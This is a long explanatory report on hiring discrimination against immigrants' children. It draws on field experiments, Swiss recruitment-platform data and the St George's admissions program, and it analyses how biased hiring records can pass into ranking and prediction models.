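The callback rate was 41% for applicants with a Swedish name, 24% for those with a Middle Eastern name and a Swedish education, and 20% for those with a Middle Eastern name who were born and educated abroad. The second group therefore had to send 1.7 times as many applications as the first for each callback. The name lowered the callback rate by 17 points, and foreign birth and education lowered it by only 5 more. The published version of this research, *Experimental Evidence of Discrimination in the Hiring of First‐ and Second‐generation Immigrants* (Carlsson, 2010), describes the two generations' chances as essentially the same. This slightly overstates the similarity, because the 5-point difference in the working paper is statistically significant.

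In the Swedish results, shop work ranks near the bottom of the occupations by percentage-point gap in callbacks but at the top by ratio. Among maths and science teachers, the Swedish-educated applicant with a Middle Eastern name had a callback rate of 33%, against 63% for the other Swedish-educated applicant, a difference of 30 points and a ratio of 1.9. Among shop assistants the rates were 3% and 19%, about half the difference in points but a ratio of more than 5. A second-generation applicant would have had to apply to about 30 shops to get one interview. These ratios are imprecise, because the teachers' figures come from 30 vacancies and only five shops invited the applicant with a Middle Eastern name.

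Swedish employers learned of the testing from extensive media coverage while the researchers were still collecting data. Carlsson's thesis, *Essays on Discrimination in Hiring*, compares replies before and after the coverage and finds no sign that employers changed their behaviour.

### Birthplace, origin and religion in five countries

Separate national experiments are hard to compare because each team chooses its own occupations, names and CVs. Midtbøen, Quillian and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discrimination in American and European Labor Markets* that little is established about how discrimination varies between countries. The GEMM project (Growth, Equal Opportunities, Migration and Markets) tried to solve this by running the same experiment in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom between 2016 and 2018. The teams sent more than 19,000 applications, one per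 vacancy, from fictitious applicants with 53 origins.

In *Almost identical but still treated differently*, Veit and Thijsen (2019) used 5,954 of these applications to separate the effect of birthplace from that of schooling. All the minority applicants had gone to school and trained in the country. Some wrote in their cover letters that they had been born there, and others that they had moved there at the age of six. They also named their family's country of origin, such as Turkey or Italy, so employers did not have to guess it from their names.

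Employers replied positively to 37% of majority applicants, 32% of minority applicants born in the country and just under 30% of those born abroad. The family's region of origin mattered more than the applicant's birthplace. Minority applicants of European origin received positive replies 34% of the time, compared with 29% for those of Middle Eastern or African origin.

| Country | Applications | Positive replies, all applicants | Ratio, majority to minority | Domestic-born minority compared with majority |
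|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 998 | 19% | 1.6 | Fewer replies |
| Norway | 684 | 33% | 1.5 | Fewer replies |
| Netherlands | 1,702 | 47% | 1.3 | Fewer replies |
| Germany | 1,143 | 49% | 1.1 | No clear difference |
| Spain | 1,427 | 13% | 1.0 | No clear difference |

The German and Spanish results are encouraging for the second generation. But in both countries, applicants of Middle Eastern or African origin still received significantly fewer replies than the majority when Veit and Thijsen did not split them by birthplace. The Spanish estimate is also imprecise because the reply rate there was only 13%. With 573 majority and 854 minority applications, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.6 percentage points either way, so the true ratio could be as high as 1.3.

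In Britain, the letters for domestic-born applicants said that the applicants had a foreign background, had been educated in Britain and had the right to work there, but not that they were born there. Mentioning the right to work may have made them sound more foreign, and British employers replied to them less often than to foreign-born applicants. The British ratio of 1.6 still measures how employers treated people schooled in Britain, but not the effect of birthplace.

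Veit and Thijsen left out applicants who mentioned a religion. Other GEMM applications signalled a religion through volunteering for a religious organisation or, for some women, a photograph with a headscarf. *Muslim by default or religious discrimination?* (Di Stasio, Lancee and colleagues, 2019) used these applications to examine whether employers object to a Muslim applicant's religion or to the country the family came from. It found that being Muslim and having a disfavoured origin each reduced an applicant's chances independently of the other. Men from more visible minorities fared especially badly, and the combined disadvantage was particularly severe in Norway.

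In *Has France a Problem with Muslims?*, Valfort (2017) replied to over 6,200 job advertisements in France with applications that kept national origin the same and varied only religion and how devout the applicant seemed. She found no significant disadvantage for Muslims who did not appear religious. Signs of devotion helped Christians and hurt Muslims, so religious Muslims had to apply twice as often as religious Christians. Her applicants were immigrants, so the size of the effect may differ for people born in France. Together, the two studies suggest that how employers treat a minority can depend a great deal on what else the application reveals.

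### The pooled evidence

Zschirnt and Ruedin's meta-analysis, *Ethnic discrimination in hiring decisions* (2016), pooled 730 tests from 42 studies in OECD countries between 1990 and 2015. According to Veit and Thijsen, the meta-analysis found little difference between studies of immigrants and studies of immigrants' children. The few experiments that test both generations directly find slightly less discrimination against the second, which fits the Swedish results. A later meta-analysis by Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2023) covers 143 experiments on ethnic discrimination from 2005 to 2020. Minority applicants received 34% fewer positive replies than equally qualified majority applicants, so majority applicants received positive replies about 1.5 times as often.

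Researchers who have looked for improvement over time have found little sign of it. Quillian and colleagues (2017) found no overall change in racial discrimination in hiring in the United States. Heath and Di Stasio, in *Racial discrimination in Britain, 1969-2017*, reviewed all published British experiments and found no downward trend either. White minorities of European heritage faced modest discrimination throughout the period.

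A pooled average is a poor guide to any particular group, and researchers disagree on how much the group matters. Midtbøen cites an Irish experiment by McGinnity and Lunn (2011), in which applicants with Irish names were more than twice as likely to hear back as those with African, Asian or German names, and the differences among those three groups were not significant. Employers there seem to have favoured Irish names over all others. In the GEMM countries, by contrast, applicants with European names faced a smaller disadvantage than those with Middle Eastern or African names. Midtbøen has since studied the question again in Norway, and Science Norway reports that the researchers believe the pattern they found reflects clear differences in status between groups.

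### Prejudice or statistical inference

Economists have two main explanations for why an employer would reject an equally qualified applicant. The first is prejudice, which they call taste-based discrimination: the employer, or the employer's staff or customers, would rather not deal with members of the group. In the second, statistical discrimination, the employer has no such dislike but cannot fully judge an applicant from a CV, and fills in the rest with a belief about the group:

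expected quality = w × (quality the application signals) + (1 − w) × (assumed group average)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the application becomes more informative. Suppose an application signals a quality of 70 out of 100, and an employer believes that majority applicants average 60 and second-generation applicants 50. With a brief CV and *w* = 0.5, the employer expects 65 from the majority applicant and 60 from the second-generation applicant. With a detailed CV and *w* = 0.9, the expectations are 69 and 68, so the difference shrinks from five points to one. If the employer is instead prejudiced and marks down every second-generation applicant by five points, the difference stays at five points however detailed the CV is.

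Researchers can test this by adding information to the applications. *What Do Field Experiments of Discrimination in Markets Tell Us?* (Rich, 2014) surveyed 67 experiments conducted since 2000 and found that more information did not significantly improve minority applicants' outcomes. It found clear evidence of statistical discrimination only in product markets, where sellers quoted minority customers higher prices.

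This counts against statistical discrimination as the whole explanation, but only if employers read the extra information. A recruiter with 200 applications may set aside those with foreign names before reading the rest, and then a better CV would not help. Carlsson and Rooth tested for this in their Swedish data, reasoning that employers short of applicants have less need to sort quickly, so the difference in callbacks should be smaller in occupations where labour is scarce. They found no such relationship, although with only 11 occupations they could easily have missed one.

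Veit and Thijsen compared applicants who had arrived in the country at the age of six with applicants born there. Both groups have the same schooling and should have much the same language skills, so if employers still prefer the domestic-born, their reason probably has little to do with ability. Employers did prefer domestic-born applicants, but only by about two percentage points, and among the individual countries the difference was significant only in the Netherlands and Spain. Veit and Thijsen interpret this as evidence of prejudice against people who seem culturally distant. They acknowledge that the much larger effect of origin is harder to interpret, because employers may believe that some origin groups are less productive on average.

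Their result also casts doubt on an earlier estimate by Carlsson and Rooth, who argued that at least 23% of the discrimination against immigrants in Sweden must be statistical, since the two applicants with Middle Eastern names shared an ethnicity and differed only in where they were born and educated. If some employers dislike a foreign birthplace for its own sake, part of that 23% could be prejudice too.

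Other patterns in the Swedish data also support prejudice as an explanation. The disadvantage of a Middle Eastern name was about 5 points larger when a man was responsible for recruitment, and it grew with the share of men at the firm. Men and women presumably know equally little about the productivity of Middle Eastern applicants, but in Swedish surveys men express more negative attitudes towards immigrants. The disadvantage was about 12 points smaller at staffing agencies, possibly because they have more experience with immigrant workers or a more thorough recruitment procedure.

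Employers may also hold beliefs that a CV does not correct. In Midtbøen's interviews with employers from the Norwegian experiment, many had a fixed image of "the immigrant" that they applied to anyone with a foreign name, including people born in Norway. Such stereotyping differs from pure dislike, and also from careful inference, which would take the applicant's Norwegian schooling into account. On balance, the experiments make it unlikely that doubts about language or qualifications explain most of the discrimination against the second generation, but they have not cleanly separated dislike from stereotypes. A firm's recruitment records would not distinguish the two either, because the applicant would be recorded as "not shortlisted" in both cases.

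### Objections to the method

A name can suggest more than origin. A Pakistani name may also make a Norwegian employer think of a working-class family or of Islam, and the experiment measures the combined effect of all these associations. Carlsson and Rooth found no significant difference between the several Middle Eastern names they used, but all of them were common names, so this is a weak test of the effect of class. The GEMM letters reduce the ambiguity about origin by stating it outright, which makes them somewhat less realistic, since few real applicants would volunteer it. None of the experiments described here varied the social class of the applicants' parents. If employers infer from a foreign name that an applicant's parents are poor, and reject the applicant for that reason, the applicant still loses the interview because of the name, but the motive is not purely ethnic.

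Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, point out that researchers can match the information in applications, but not how much the groups vary in qualities that applications don't show. Suppose employers believe that these qualities are normally distributed with the same average in both groups, but with a standard deviation of 1 in the majority and 0.8 in the minority. An employer who wants someone at least 1 above the average would expect 16% of majority applicants and 11% of minority applicants to qualify. That would produce a majority-to-minority ratio of 1.5, although the employer thinks equally well of both groups on average. An employer who only rules out people more than 1 below the average would expect 84% of majority and 89% of minority applicants to qualify, and would prefer minority applicants.

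Only ten existing studies had enough information for a correction. When Neumark and Rich applied it, just over half of the labour-market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. This should lower confidence in any single ratio as a measure of how poorly employers think of a group. It does not mean that employers treated the applicants equally, because an employer who invites one of two applicants with equivalent CVs based on a belief about how much each group varies is still using origin to decide. The correction mostly affects what can be concluded about employers' reasons, and about whether the same ratio would hold for applicants who are much stronger or weaker than the fictitious ones.

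Callbacks also measure only the first stage of hiring. An applicant who gets an interview can still face discrimination in it or when negotiating pay. Midtbøen cites a review by Riach and Rich (2002), which found that in experiments where people applied in person, most of the discrimination happened before the interview. If so, callbacks capture most of it. They correspond closely to the label "shortlisted" in a firm's records, but only loosely to "hired" and not at all to "rated well".

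The last main objection is that researchers can only test vacancies that firms advertise. Carlsson and Rooth also had to exclude about 20% of the Swedish openings they found because these did not accept applications by email. Many people find work through relatives and friends, which a fictitious applicant cannot do. The direction of the resulting error is unclear. Informal hiring could shut out people whose parents know few employers, or it could let applicants avoid prejudiced recruiters.

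The choice of occupations has a similar effect. Midtbøen would have found little discrimination in Norway if he had tested only nurses and pre-school teachers, but a ratio above 2 if he had tested only drivers. Real jobseekers also choose where to apply differently from researchers. Those who expect discrimination may avoid the employers most likely to reject them. If they do, an average over all employers overstates the discrimination they encounter. Most fictitious applicants are also young and live in large cities, so the experiments provide little evidence about older second-generation workers.

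### Do the experiments explain the employment penalty?

A large difference in callbacks can produce a small difference in employment. Suppose 1% of workers lose their jobs each month, and 19% of unemployed majority jobseekers find one. Unemployment settles at 1 / (1 + 19) = 5%. If second-generation jobseekers are 25% less likely to find a job in any month, matching the Norwegian difference in callbacks, their unemployment settles at 1 / (1 + 14.25) = 6.6%. They take longer to find work, but most of them are employed at any given time.

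In *Evidence of Ethnic Discrimination in the Swedish Labor Market Using Experimental Data*, Carlsson and Rooth (2006) ran simulations based on an earlier experiment with Arabic-sounding men's names. One in four employers discriminated, but this accounted for less than a sixth of the unemployment gap between natives and immigrants. That gap also reflects foreign education and limited Swedish, so discrimination could account for a larger share of the second generation's smaller gap.

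In *Ethnic Penalties and Hiring Discrimination*, Zwysen, Di Stasio and Heath (2020) compared results from hiring experiments with survey estimates of employment penalties for each ethnic group in Britain. The experiments were the British part of GEMM and a 2008–09 study that sent three applications to each of 987 vacancies. For the same years, they used the Labour Force Survey to estimate each group's odds of being in work rather than unemployed, compared with the white British. The estimates adjust for qualifications, age, region, citizenship and family situation. They exclude people who were not looking for work, which makes the penalties more comparable with what happens to jobseekers.

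The two kinds of evidence broadly agree. Zwysen and colleagues find that groups facing more hiring discrimination also tend to have larger employment penalties. For instance, white minorities from western Europe and the United States did not receive significantly fewer callbacks than the white British in GEMM, and in previous research white minorities generally do at least as well as the majority in the British labour market.

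But among the groups that do face discrimination, similar treatment by employers did not mean similar employment penalties. In the 2008–09 experiment, employers discriminated about equally against applicants with Chinese, Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi, black African and black Caribbean names. Yet before adjustment, 93% of Chinese and 92% of Indian people in the labour force had a job in 2007–10, close to the white British rate of 94%, compared with 86% for the two black groups and 85% for the Pakistani and Bangladeshi group. The penalties followed the same pattern after adjustment.

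Zwysen and colleagues suspect that some groups avoid discrimination through their social networks and community resources, or by searching for work more strategically. Their own survey figures offer only mixed support for the network explanation. In 2007–10, people of Pakistani and Bangladeshi origin were the most likely to look for work through people they knew (12%, compared with 8% of Indian and 9% of Chinese people) and the most likely to have found their job that way, yet they had one of the worst employment penalties. The quality of a network may matter more than how often people use it, since relatives with low-paid or insecure jobs can pass on only the vacancies they hear about. Family wealth and parents' occupations could also help explain the penalty, because the estimates do not adjust for them.

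The survey groups also include many immigrants, whereas the fictitious applicants had British qualifications. Only 48% of the black African group were UK citizens in 2007–10, compared with 72% of the Indian group. Adjusting for citizenship and level of education removes some of this difference, but not the effect of a foreign degree or an accent. Comparing only people born in Britain would be a fairer test of whether hiring discrimination explains the second generation's penalty.

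Differences in callback ratios between countries do not consistently match differences in employment gaps either. Norway had one of the highest callback ratios in GEMM, yet the second generation there was more likely to have a job than the majority in 2023. In Germany, where the ratio was only 1.1, earlier studies found substantial penalties for the children of non-European immigrants. The two measures do match when Germany is compared with the Netherlands. Thijssen, Lancee and colleagues (2021) note in *Discrimination against Turkish minorities in Germany and the Netherlands* that people of Turkish origin do slightly better in the German labour market than in the Dutch one, and the GEMM ratio for all minorities was also lower in Germany. Five countries are too few to establish how much of a national penalty comes from employers.

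## Recruiters' recorded choices, and an early program built to copy them

Researchers can also measure unequal treatment in records of real recruiters choosing among real jobseekers, if they know everything the recruiter knew about each person. A firm's own files rarely contain all of that information, because a manager may have met the applicant or called a former employer. Online recruitment platforms come closer, since recruiters there make their first choices from what is on the screen and the platform stores every click.

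### Clicks on a Swiss recruitment platform

Job-Room, the platform of the Swiss public employment service, displays the profiles of registered jobseekers to employers and recruitment agencies. Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler obtained its anonymised records for March to December 2017 and published their results in *Nature* in 2021. The records cover 452,729 searches by 43,352 recruiters.

Kopp (2024), in *Do Recruiters Penalize Men Who Prefer Low Hours?*, uses the same data to study part-time work and describes what recruiters did and saw:

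1. The recruiter enters criteria, typically an occupation and a place, and gets a list of up to 100 jobseekers who match them exactly. Each entry gives the person's gender, canton, desired hours and availability, plus any extra skills.
2. The recruiter opens some of the profiles, which give work experience, education and languages. Registered recruitment agencies can also see nationality, and the name if the jobseeker has agreed to this. Recruiters spend an average of nine seconds on a profile.
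3. To reach someone, the recruiter has to click a contact button at the bottom of the profile.

Registered recruiters ran 73% of the searches. Unregistered recruiters could guess a jobseeker's origin only from clues such as languages or a foreign diploma.

The researchers estimate the effect of origin with a regression of roughly this form:

chance of a contact = β × origin + γX + δₛ

*X* stands for everything else the recruiter could see about the jobseeker, and δₛ is a separate number for each search. δₛ captures whatever is the same throughout a search, such as the recruiter and the occupation, so β is estimated only by comparing people on the same list. *X* also has to include combinations of traits, because recruiters may, for example, value a driving licence more in someone with little experience. There are thousands of possible combinations, so Kopp uses an algorithm to select those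 that predict either a contact or the traits he is studying, and ends up with 2,307 control variables.

This largely avoids the problem of omitted traits in survey estimates. A recruiter may care about a jobseeker's school grades or family contacts, but cannot act on them if they are not on the screen. Kopp tested this with age and previous wage, which he knew from the unemployment register but recruiters could not see. Both would probably matter to an employer, but neither had a significant effect on contacts. The main weakness is a free-text field for extra skills, which 61% of jobseekers filled in. The researchers coded the text automatically and may have missed something that recruiters noticed.

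Hangartner and colleagues find that recruiters were on average 6.5% less likely to contact immigrant jobseekers than otherwise identical Swiss jobseekers. According to Swissinfo's *Foreigners face discrimination in online recruitment, study confirms*, the penalty ranged from 4% to 19% depending on origin and was largest for people from the Balkans, Africa, the Middle East and Asia. These differences are relative. In Kopp's data, recruiters contacted about 44 of every 100 people whose profiles they opened, so a 6.5% penalty means about three fewer contacts per 100 profiles opened, and a 19% penalty means about eight fewer.

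Kopp finds that jobseekers who wanted to work 90% of full-time hours were 10% less likely to get a contact than those who wanted full-time work. The average effect of foreign origin was therefore smaller than the effect of wanting to work about four fewer hours a week, but the effect for the worst-treated groups was considerably larger.

The Swiss average is also well below the 25% difference in callbacks in the Norwegian experiment with fictitious applicants. This is probably partly because it includes immigrants from other European countries, whom recruiters may treat much like the Swiss, and partly because a click commits a recruiter to less than an interview invitation does, so some of the discrimination could happen later. Agencies ran most of the Swiss searches, which may also have lowered the average, since staffing agencies in Sweden discriminated less than other employers.

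### Time of day

Recruiters went through all profiles faster just before lunch (11:00 to 11:59) and at the end of the working day (17:00 to 17:59). The London School of Economics, where Hangartner worked, reported in its summary *Big data from online recruitment platforms show discrimination* (2021) that discrimination was up to 20% higher in those hours. A 20% increase would raise a 10% penalty to 12%.

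Hangartner and colleagues interpret this as a sign of unconscious bias, which may have more influence when people are tired or want to go home. The pattern also fits statistical discrimination, since recruiters rely more on beliefs about a group when they read less of a profile. A fixed dislike of immigrants would not explain on its own why the same recruiter treated the same kind of profile differently at different hours.

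LSE reports only very small differences in the time recruiters spent on the profiles of minority and majority jobseekers. This suggests that recruiters, at least on this platform, looked at minority jobseekers' profiles and then contacted them less often, rather than setting their applications aside unread. A high level of work experience did not make up for the disadvantage.

LSE estimates that each contact click raises a jobseeker's chance of finding a job within three months by 2%. The average jobseeker in Kopp's data received nearly six contacts. If the effects add up, losing 6.5% of those contacts would lower the chance of finding a job by less than 1%, and losing 19% would lower it by about 2%. Clicks on this platform therefore cannot account for much of an employment gap, although the same recruiters may well make similar choices elsewhere. The data also over-represent lower-skilled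 occupations and contain few management jobs.

### How far the results cover people born in Switzerland

The study's origin groups do not separate the second generation from immigrants, since their definitions do not mention birthplace. According to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *How recruiters discriminate on employment websites*, jobseekers counted as "typically" Swiss if they were Swiss citizens, spoke one or more of the national languages and had a name that sounded Swiss. Those who counted as "typically" foreign were citizens of another country, had a name that sounded foreign and spoke a language from their country of origin.

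Birth in Switzerland does not automatically make someone a Swiss citizen. A person born in Zurich to Turkish parents, who speaks Turkish and has never naturalised, would therefore count as typically foreign. If they had naturalised, they would fit neither description. The foreign groups combine immigrants with an unknown number of people born in Switzerland, so the 6.5% is not an estimate for the second generation.

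Kopp does not list birthplace among the details in a profile either. A recruiter who saw a Turkish name and nationality would have had to infer from the education and language entries whether the person grew up in Switzerland. In the Swedish experiment with three applicants, the name lowered callbacks far more than foreign birth and education did. Swiss-born jobseekers with foreign names and passports therefore plausibly faced much of the same penalty, but the Swiss data do not establish this.

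### Why a ranking system would learn from clicks

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, describes how platforms came to rank candidates using records of clicks, applications, messages and hires, much as search engines and advertisers use clicks. Hires are the most informative of these records, but they are rare and arrive late. Platforms collect huge numbers of clicks at no extra cost, although clicks are a weaker signal of quality.

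Job-Room's records give an idea of the quantities. The counts are Kopp's.

| Recorded event | Number | What the recruiter had seen by then |
|---|---|---|
| Profile appears on a list | 17.4 million | Nothing yet |
| Recruiter opens the profile | 4.0 million | Gender, canton, hours, availability, extra skills |
| Recruiter clicks the contact button | Nearly 1.8 million | The full profile, in many cases with nationality and name |

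A developer could label each profile a recruiter opened 1 if the recruiter contacted the person and 0 if not. A model trained on these labels would learn which profiles recruiters tended to contact. If its features included nationality or languages, it would learn that recruiters contacted some origin groups less often than others with the same experience and education, and it would rank people from those groups lower.

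Using opened profiles as the labels instead would probably give a less biased result, because recruiters decide which profiles to open before they can see a name, a nationality or a list of languages. But opening a profile is weaker evidence that the person is suitable, since the recruiter has not yet seen any work experience.

Missing clicks are also hard to interpret. Recruiters never opened 77% of the profiles on their lists. If a developer labels all of these 0, the model treats people the recruiter never scrolled down to as though the recruiter had rejected them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* notes that a missing application is similarly ambiguous, since the person may not have seen the vacancy, may not have wanted it or may have expected to be turned down.

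Job-Room showed exact matches in no predetermined order, so the Swiss study did not test a ranking system, but it is evidence about data that such a system could learn from. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, does use a ranking system. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes how Jobindex's recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs to find candidates for a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender has first shown them a list of suggestions, based on how well the text of each CV matches the job advertisement.

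Jobindex logs whom its recruiters view, click on and contact, but it does not know whom the companies hire. It trained the recommender on the replies of contacted candidates, who can say whether the job suits them. Across 58,765 vacancies, about 15% of contacted candidates replied positively, 14% replied negatively and the rest did not answer. This label records the candidate's opinion rather than the recruiter's, but it is another selective label because it exists only for people a recruiter chose to contact.

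Jobindex hides names, photographs and dates of birth from its recruiters, so they have fewer clues to candidates' origin than many Job-Room users had. Kaya and Bogers tested the candidate lists for gender bias but not for bias by origin. By their measure, the recommender's lists were less fair than the lists recruiters made without it, and recruiters who looked at its suggestions before searching for themselves made the fairest lists.

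### The admissions program at St George's

The best-documented early case of a program that copied biased selection decisions comes from student admissions, not hiring. In the 1970s, Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to screen applications. The school rejected about three-quarters of applicants on their written applications alone and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed, so the first screening decided most outcomes. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen wanted to save time and hoped to make the process fairer by treating every applicant consistently.

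*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes how Franglen built the program. He analysed how the admissions staff made their choices, wrote rules to imitate them, and adjusted the rules by hand, without a learning algorithm, until the program's results matched the staff's. In 1979, both the program and the selection panel assessed the applicants, and the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982, the program was doing all the initial screening.

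The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth and classified each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". It could take 15 points off an applicant's score for a non-European name, and it took off 3 on average for being a woman. A child of immigrants who was born and schooled in Britain could therefore lose points for having a non-European surname. Lowry and Macpherson note that everyone who applied on this form would have had a good command of English, so doubts about language could not justify the difference.

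Some staff knew about these rules. An internal review noticed them, but Franglen assured the committee that they came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. In 1984, William Evans, a junior administrator, raised concerns, and his manager told him to keep them confidential.

*A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) describes how Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, found out about the penalties. In November 1986, he walked past an office where Evans was processing applications and saw questions about gender and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to enter one applicant as a white man, and the program gave a score of 19, which meant an interview. When Evans changed the applicant to a non-white woman, the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. IEEE Spectrum describes the penalties as points taken off, but in Collier's account a higher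 score was worse. His figures match the reported penalties of 15 and 3 points if the program added them to the score (19 + 15 + 3 = 37).

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's race relations law. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The Commission criticised staff who had not known what the program contained and those who had known but failed to report it. It decided not to serve a non-discrimination notice, and the school offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

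St George's nevertheless had a better record than most London medical schools. Lowry and Macpherson report that 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. They point out that such percentages mean little without the corresponding share of applicants, and the Commission recommended adding a question on racial origin to the application form.

### Accuracy and bias

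The program's close match with the selectors helped persuade the school to rely on it, but the match could not show that the decisions were fair, because a program that imitates biased selectors more closely will match them better. The match was also a poor measure of the size of the bias. The Commission's upper estimate of 60 applicants is 3% of the 2,000, so even a program without the name and sex penalties would have made the same decision as the existing one in the great majority of cases.

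*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius's 2018 study for the Council of Europe, uses St George's as an example of biased training data. The comparison is fair as far as the result goes, because Franglen tried to reproduce past decisions, as a learning algorithm does with its labels. But he could read every rule in his program and chose to keep the ones about names and birthplaces. A developer who trains a model on millions of clicks may never see a rule about origin, particularly if the model infers origin from an applicant's languages or district.

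The Swiss data show bias in the records of hiring decisions, but they don't include a system trained on those records. The St George's program reproduced the bias in past decisions, but it was used for admissions and its rules were fitted by hand. Together, the two cases make it likely that a ranking model trained on biased contact clicks would favour the same groups as the recruiters did, though neither case measures how strongly.

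Franglen's aim of consistency also has a drawback when the past decisions are biased. Swiss recruiters discriminated more at some hours than at others, and some presumably discriminated more than their colleagues. A single model trained on all their clicks would tend to learn an average penalty and apply it to every search, including those by recruiters who had treated everyone alike.

Collier could expose the program at St George's by changing two entries on a form and seeing how the score changed. The same test is harder on a model that has no entry for origin, because a tester would have to know which other features stand in for it and change them all at once.

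## How an employment penalty passes from labels into predictions

A model trained on records of biased hiring may or may not be biased against the same people, depending mainly on the label and on how the employers discriminated. This is easier to follow in an invented example, where everyone's true suitability is known.

### The same applicants under three kinds of bias

Suppose 1,000 majority and 1,000 second-generation people apply for similar jobs, and half of each group would do the work well. Their files list the same education and experience, so a file gives no hint of who is suitable. Managers find out a little more at interviews. They hire 40% of the suitable majority applicants and 10% of the unsuitable ones, 250 people in all. They could treat the second generation worse in several ways:

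- Case A: Managers throw away three in ten second-generation applications unread and treat the rest normally. They hire 28% of the suitable applicants and 7% of the unsuitable ones.
- Case B: Managers read every application but expect a better interview from second-generation applicants. They hire 28% of the suitable applicants and 2% of the unsuitable ones.
- Case C: Managers hire as in Case B, and later rate a fifth of the second-generation employees who do the job well as poor performers.

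| | Majority | Second generation, Case A | Second generation, Case B | Second generation, Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people hired | 200 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Unsuitable people hired | 50 | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of applicants hired | 25% | 17.5% | 15% | 15% |
| Share of hires rated good | 80% | 80% | 93% | 75% |
| Share of applicants hired and rated good | 20% | 14% | 14% | 11% |

Since the files are otherwise identical, a model that uses origin as a feature will give each applicant the average for their group, so the percentages in the table are also the model's scores.

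If the label is "hired", the second generation gets a lower score in every case. If the label is "rated good" and the developer trains only on people the firm hired, the penalty disappears in Case A, becomes an advantage in Case B and remains in Case C. If the developer instead keeps all the applicants and enters a zero for anyone without a good rating, including those the firm never hired, the penalty appears in every case.

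In Case A, the managers reject the same proportion of suitable and unsuitable applicants, so the share of their hires who are suitable does not change. In Case B, the higher bar excludes 100 people whom the managers would have hired if they had belonged to the majority. Only 60 of them are suitable, compared with 80% of majority hires, so excluding them raises the share of suitable people among those still hired.

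### When bias produces a favourable prediction

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call the result in Case B "bias reversal". They prove that, under certain conditions, the more biased a manager is against a group, the more favourable the resulting model is towards it. Their manager hires an applicant if

expected performance ≥ c + τR

Here *c* is the bar for the majority, *R* is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and *τ* is how much higher the bar is for the disadvantaged group. The manager's expectation draws on the recorded features and also on impressions that nobody records. A model trained on the people hired has only the features, so it predicts

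prediction = average for everyone with those features + average extra quality of those who cleared the bar

In Case B, the average across all members of each group is 50%. The extra quality of those who get through adds 30 points to the prediction for the majority and 43 for the second generation. With a larger *τ*, fewer but better people get through, which raises the prediction and makes it less accurate, because the true figure is still 50%.

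Bias reversal requires that the firm have performance data only for people it hired, that its bias consist of holding the second generation to a higher standard, and that managers know something useful that the files omit. If the files recorded every interview in full, the model could compare people who had interviewed equally well, and the second generation's advantage would disappear. Case A shows no reversal because throwing applications away unread does not hold applicants to a higher standard. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the performance label is accurate, which is not true in Case C.

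The theorem compares a model trained on a biased manager's records with one trained on a fairer manager's, so it does not guarantee that the disadvantaged group will outscore the majority. It also works in the other direction. If managers set a lower bar for a group to hire more of its members, the group's hires will perform worse on average and a model will learn to rank the group lower.

Rambachan and Roth tested the result on records of New York police searches from 2008 to 2013, where the outcome was whether the police found contraband. They created versions of the data with different levels of bias against African Americans by treating some searches as if they had never happened. As the bias grew, a model trained to predict contraband among the people searched put fewer African Americans in the riskier half. Models trained to predict who was searched, or trained on data that counted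 everyone unsearched as carrying nothing, put more African Americans in that half. Because Rambachan and Roth created the bias with their own threshold rule, the test confirms that the mathematics works with realistic data, but not that police or employers discriminate in this way.

### Managers can change the performance itself

*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) provides some evidence on how employers discriminate. It followed 204 new cashiers in 34 stores of one French supermarket chain. Their names suggested that 28% were of North African or sub-Saharan African origin, although some of them may have been immigrants themselves. A computer program set the cashiers' shifts, so which manager a cashier worked under on a given day was close to random. An implicit association test measured managers' bias by timing how quickly they paired North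 African names with words for good or bad employees.

Minority and majority cashiers performed equally well on average, but on days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served an estimated 9% more customers. Under biased managers, they scanned items more slowly and were absent more often, apparently because these managers interacted with them less. Glover and colleagues consider these results consistent with a higher hiring standard for minority applicants, as in Case B.

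Biased managers then cancelled out the advantage, much as in Case C, but by lowering the minority cashiers' actual output rather than misreporting it. Using scanning speeds instead of managers' opinions as the label would therefore not remove the bias. A model trained on these cashiers' average output would predict equal performance for the two groups, which would not reflect how well the minority cashiers worked under unbiased managers. The chain also considered managers' observations when deciding which cashiers to keep after six months, so a "stayed" label could also be biased.

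### Testing a model only on people the firm hired

In Case B, a developer who tested the model on other people the firm had hired would find nothing wrong with it. As predicted, 80% of the majority hires and 93% of the second-generation hires would have good ratings. The model is wrong about applicants in general, but the test would miss the error because the labels are selective: the firm has no ratings for the applicants it rejected. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty with bail decisions, and *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) discusses it for AI systems more widely.

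Statistical corrections can give more weight to hires who resemble rejected applicants. But De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail, even when the records contain everything the decision-makers saw. For example, if a firm has never hired anyone with a certain kind of background, it has no such hires to weight more heavily.

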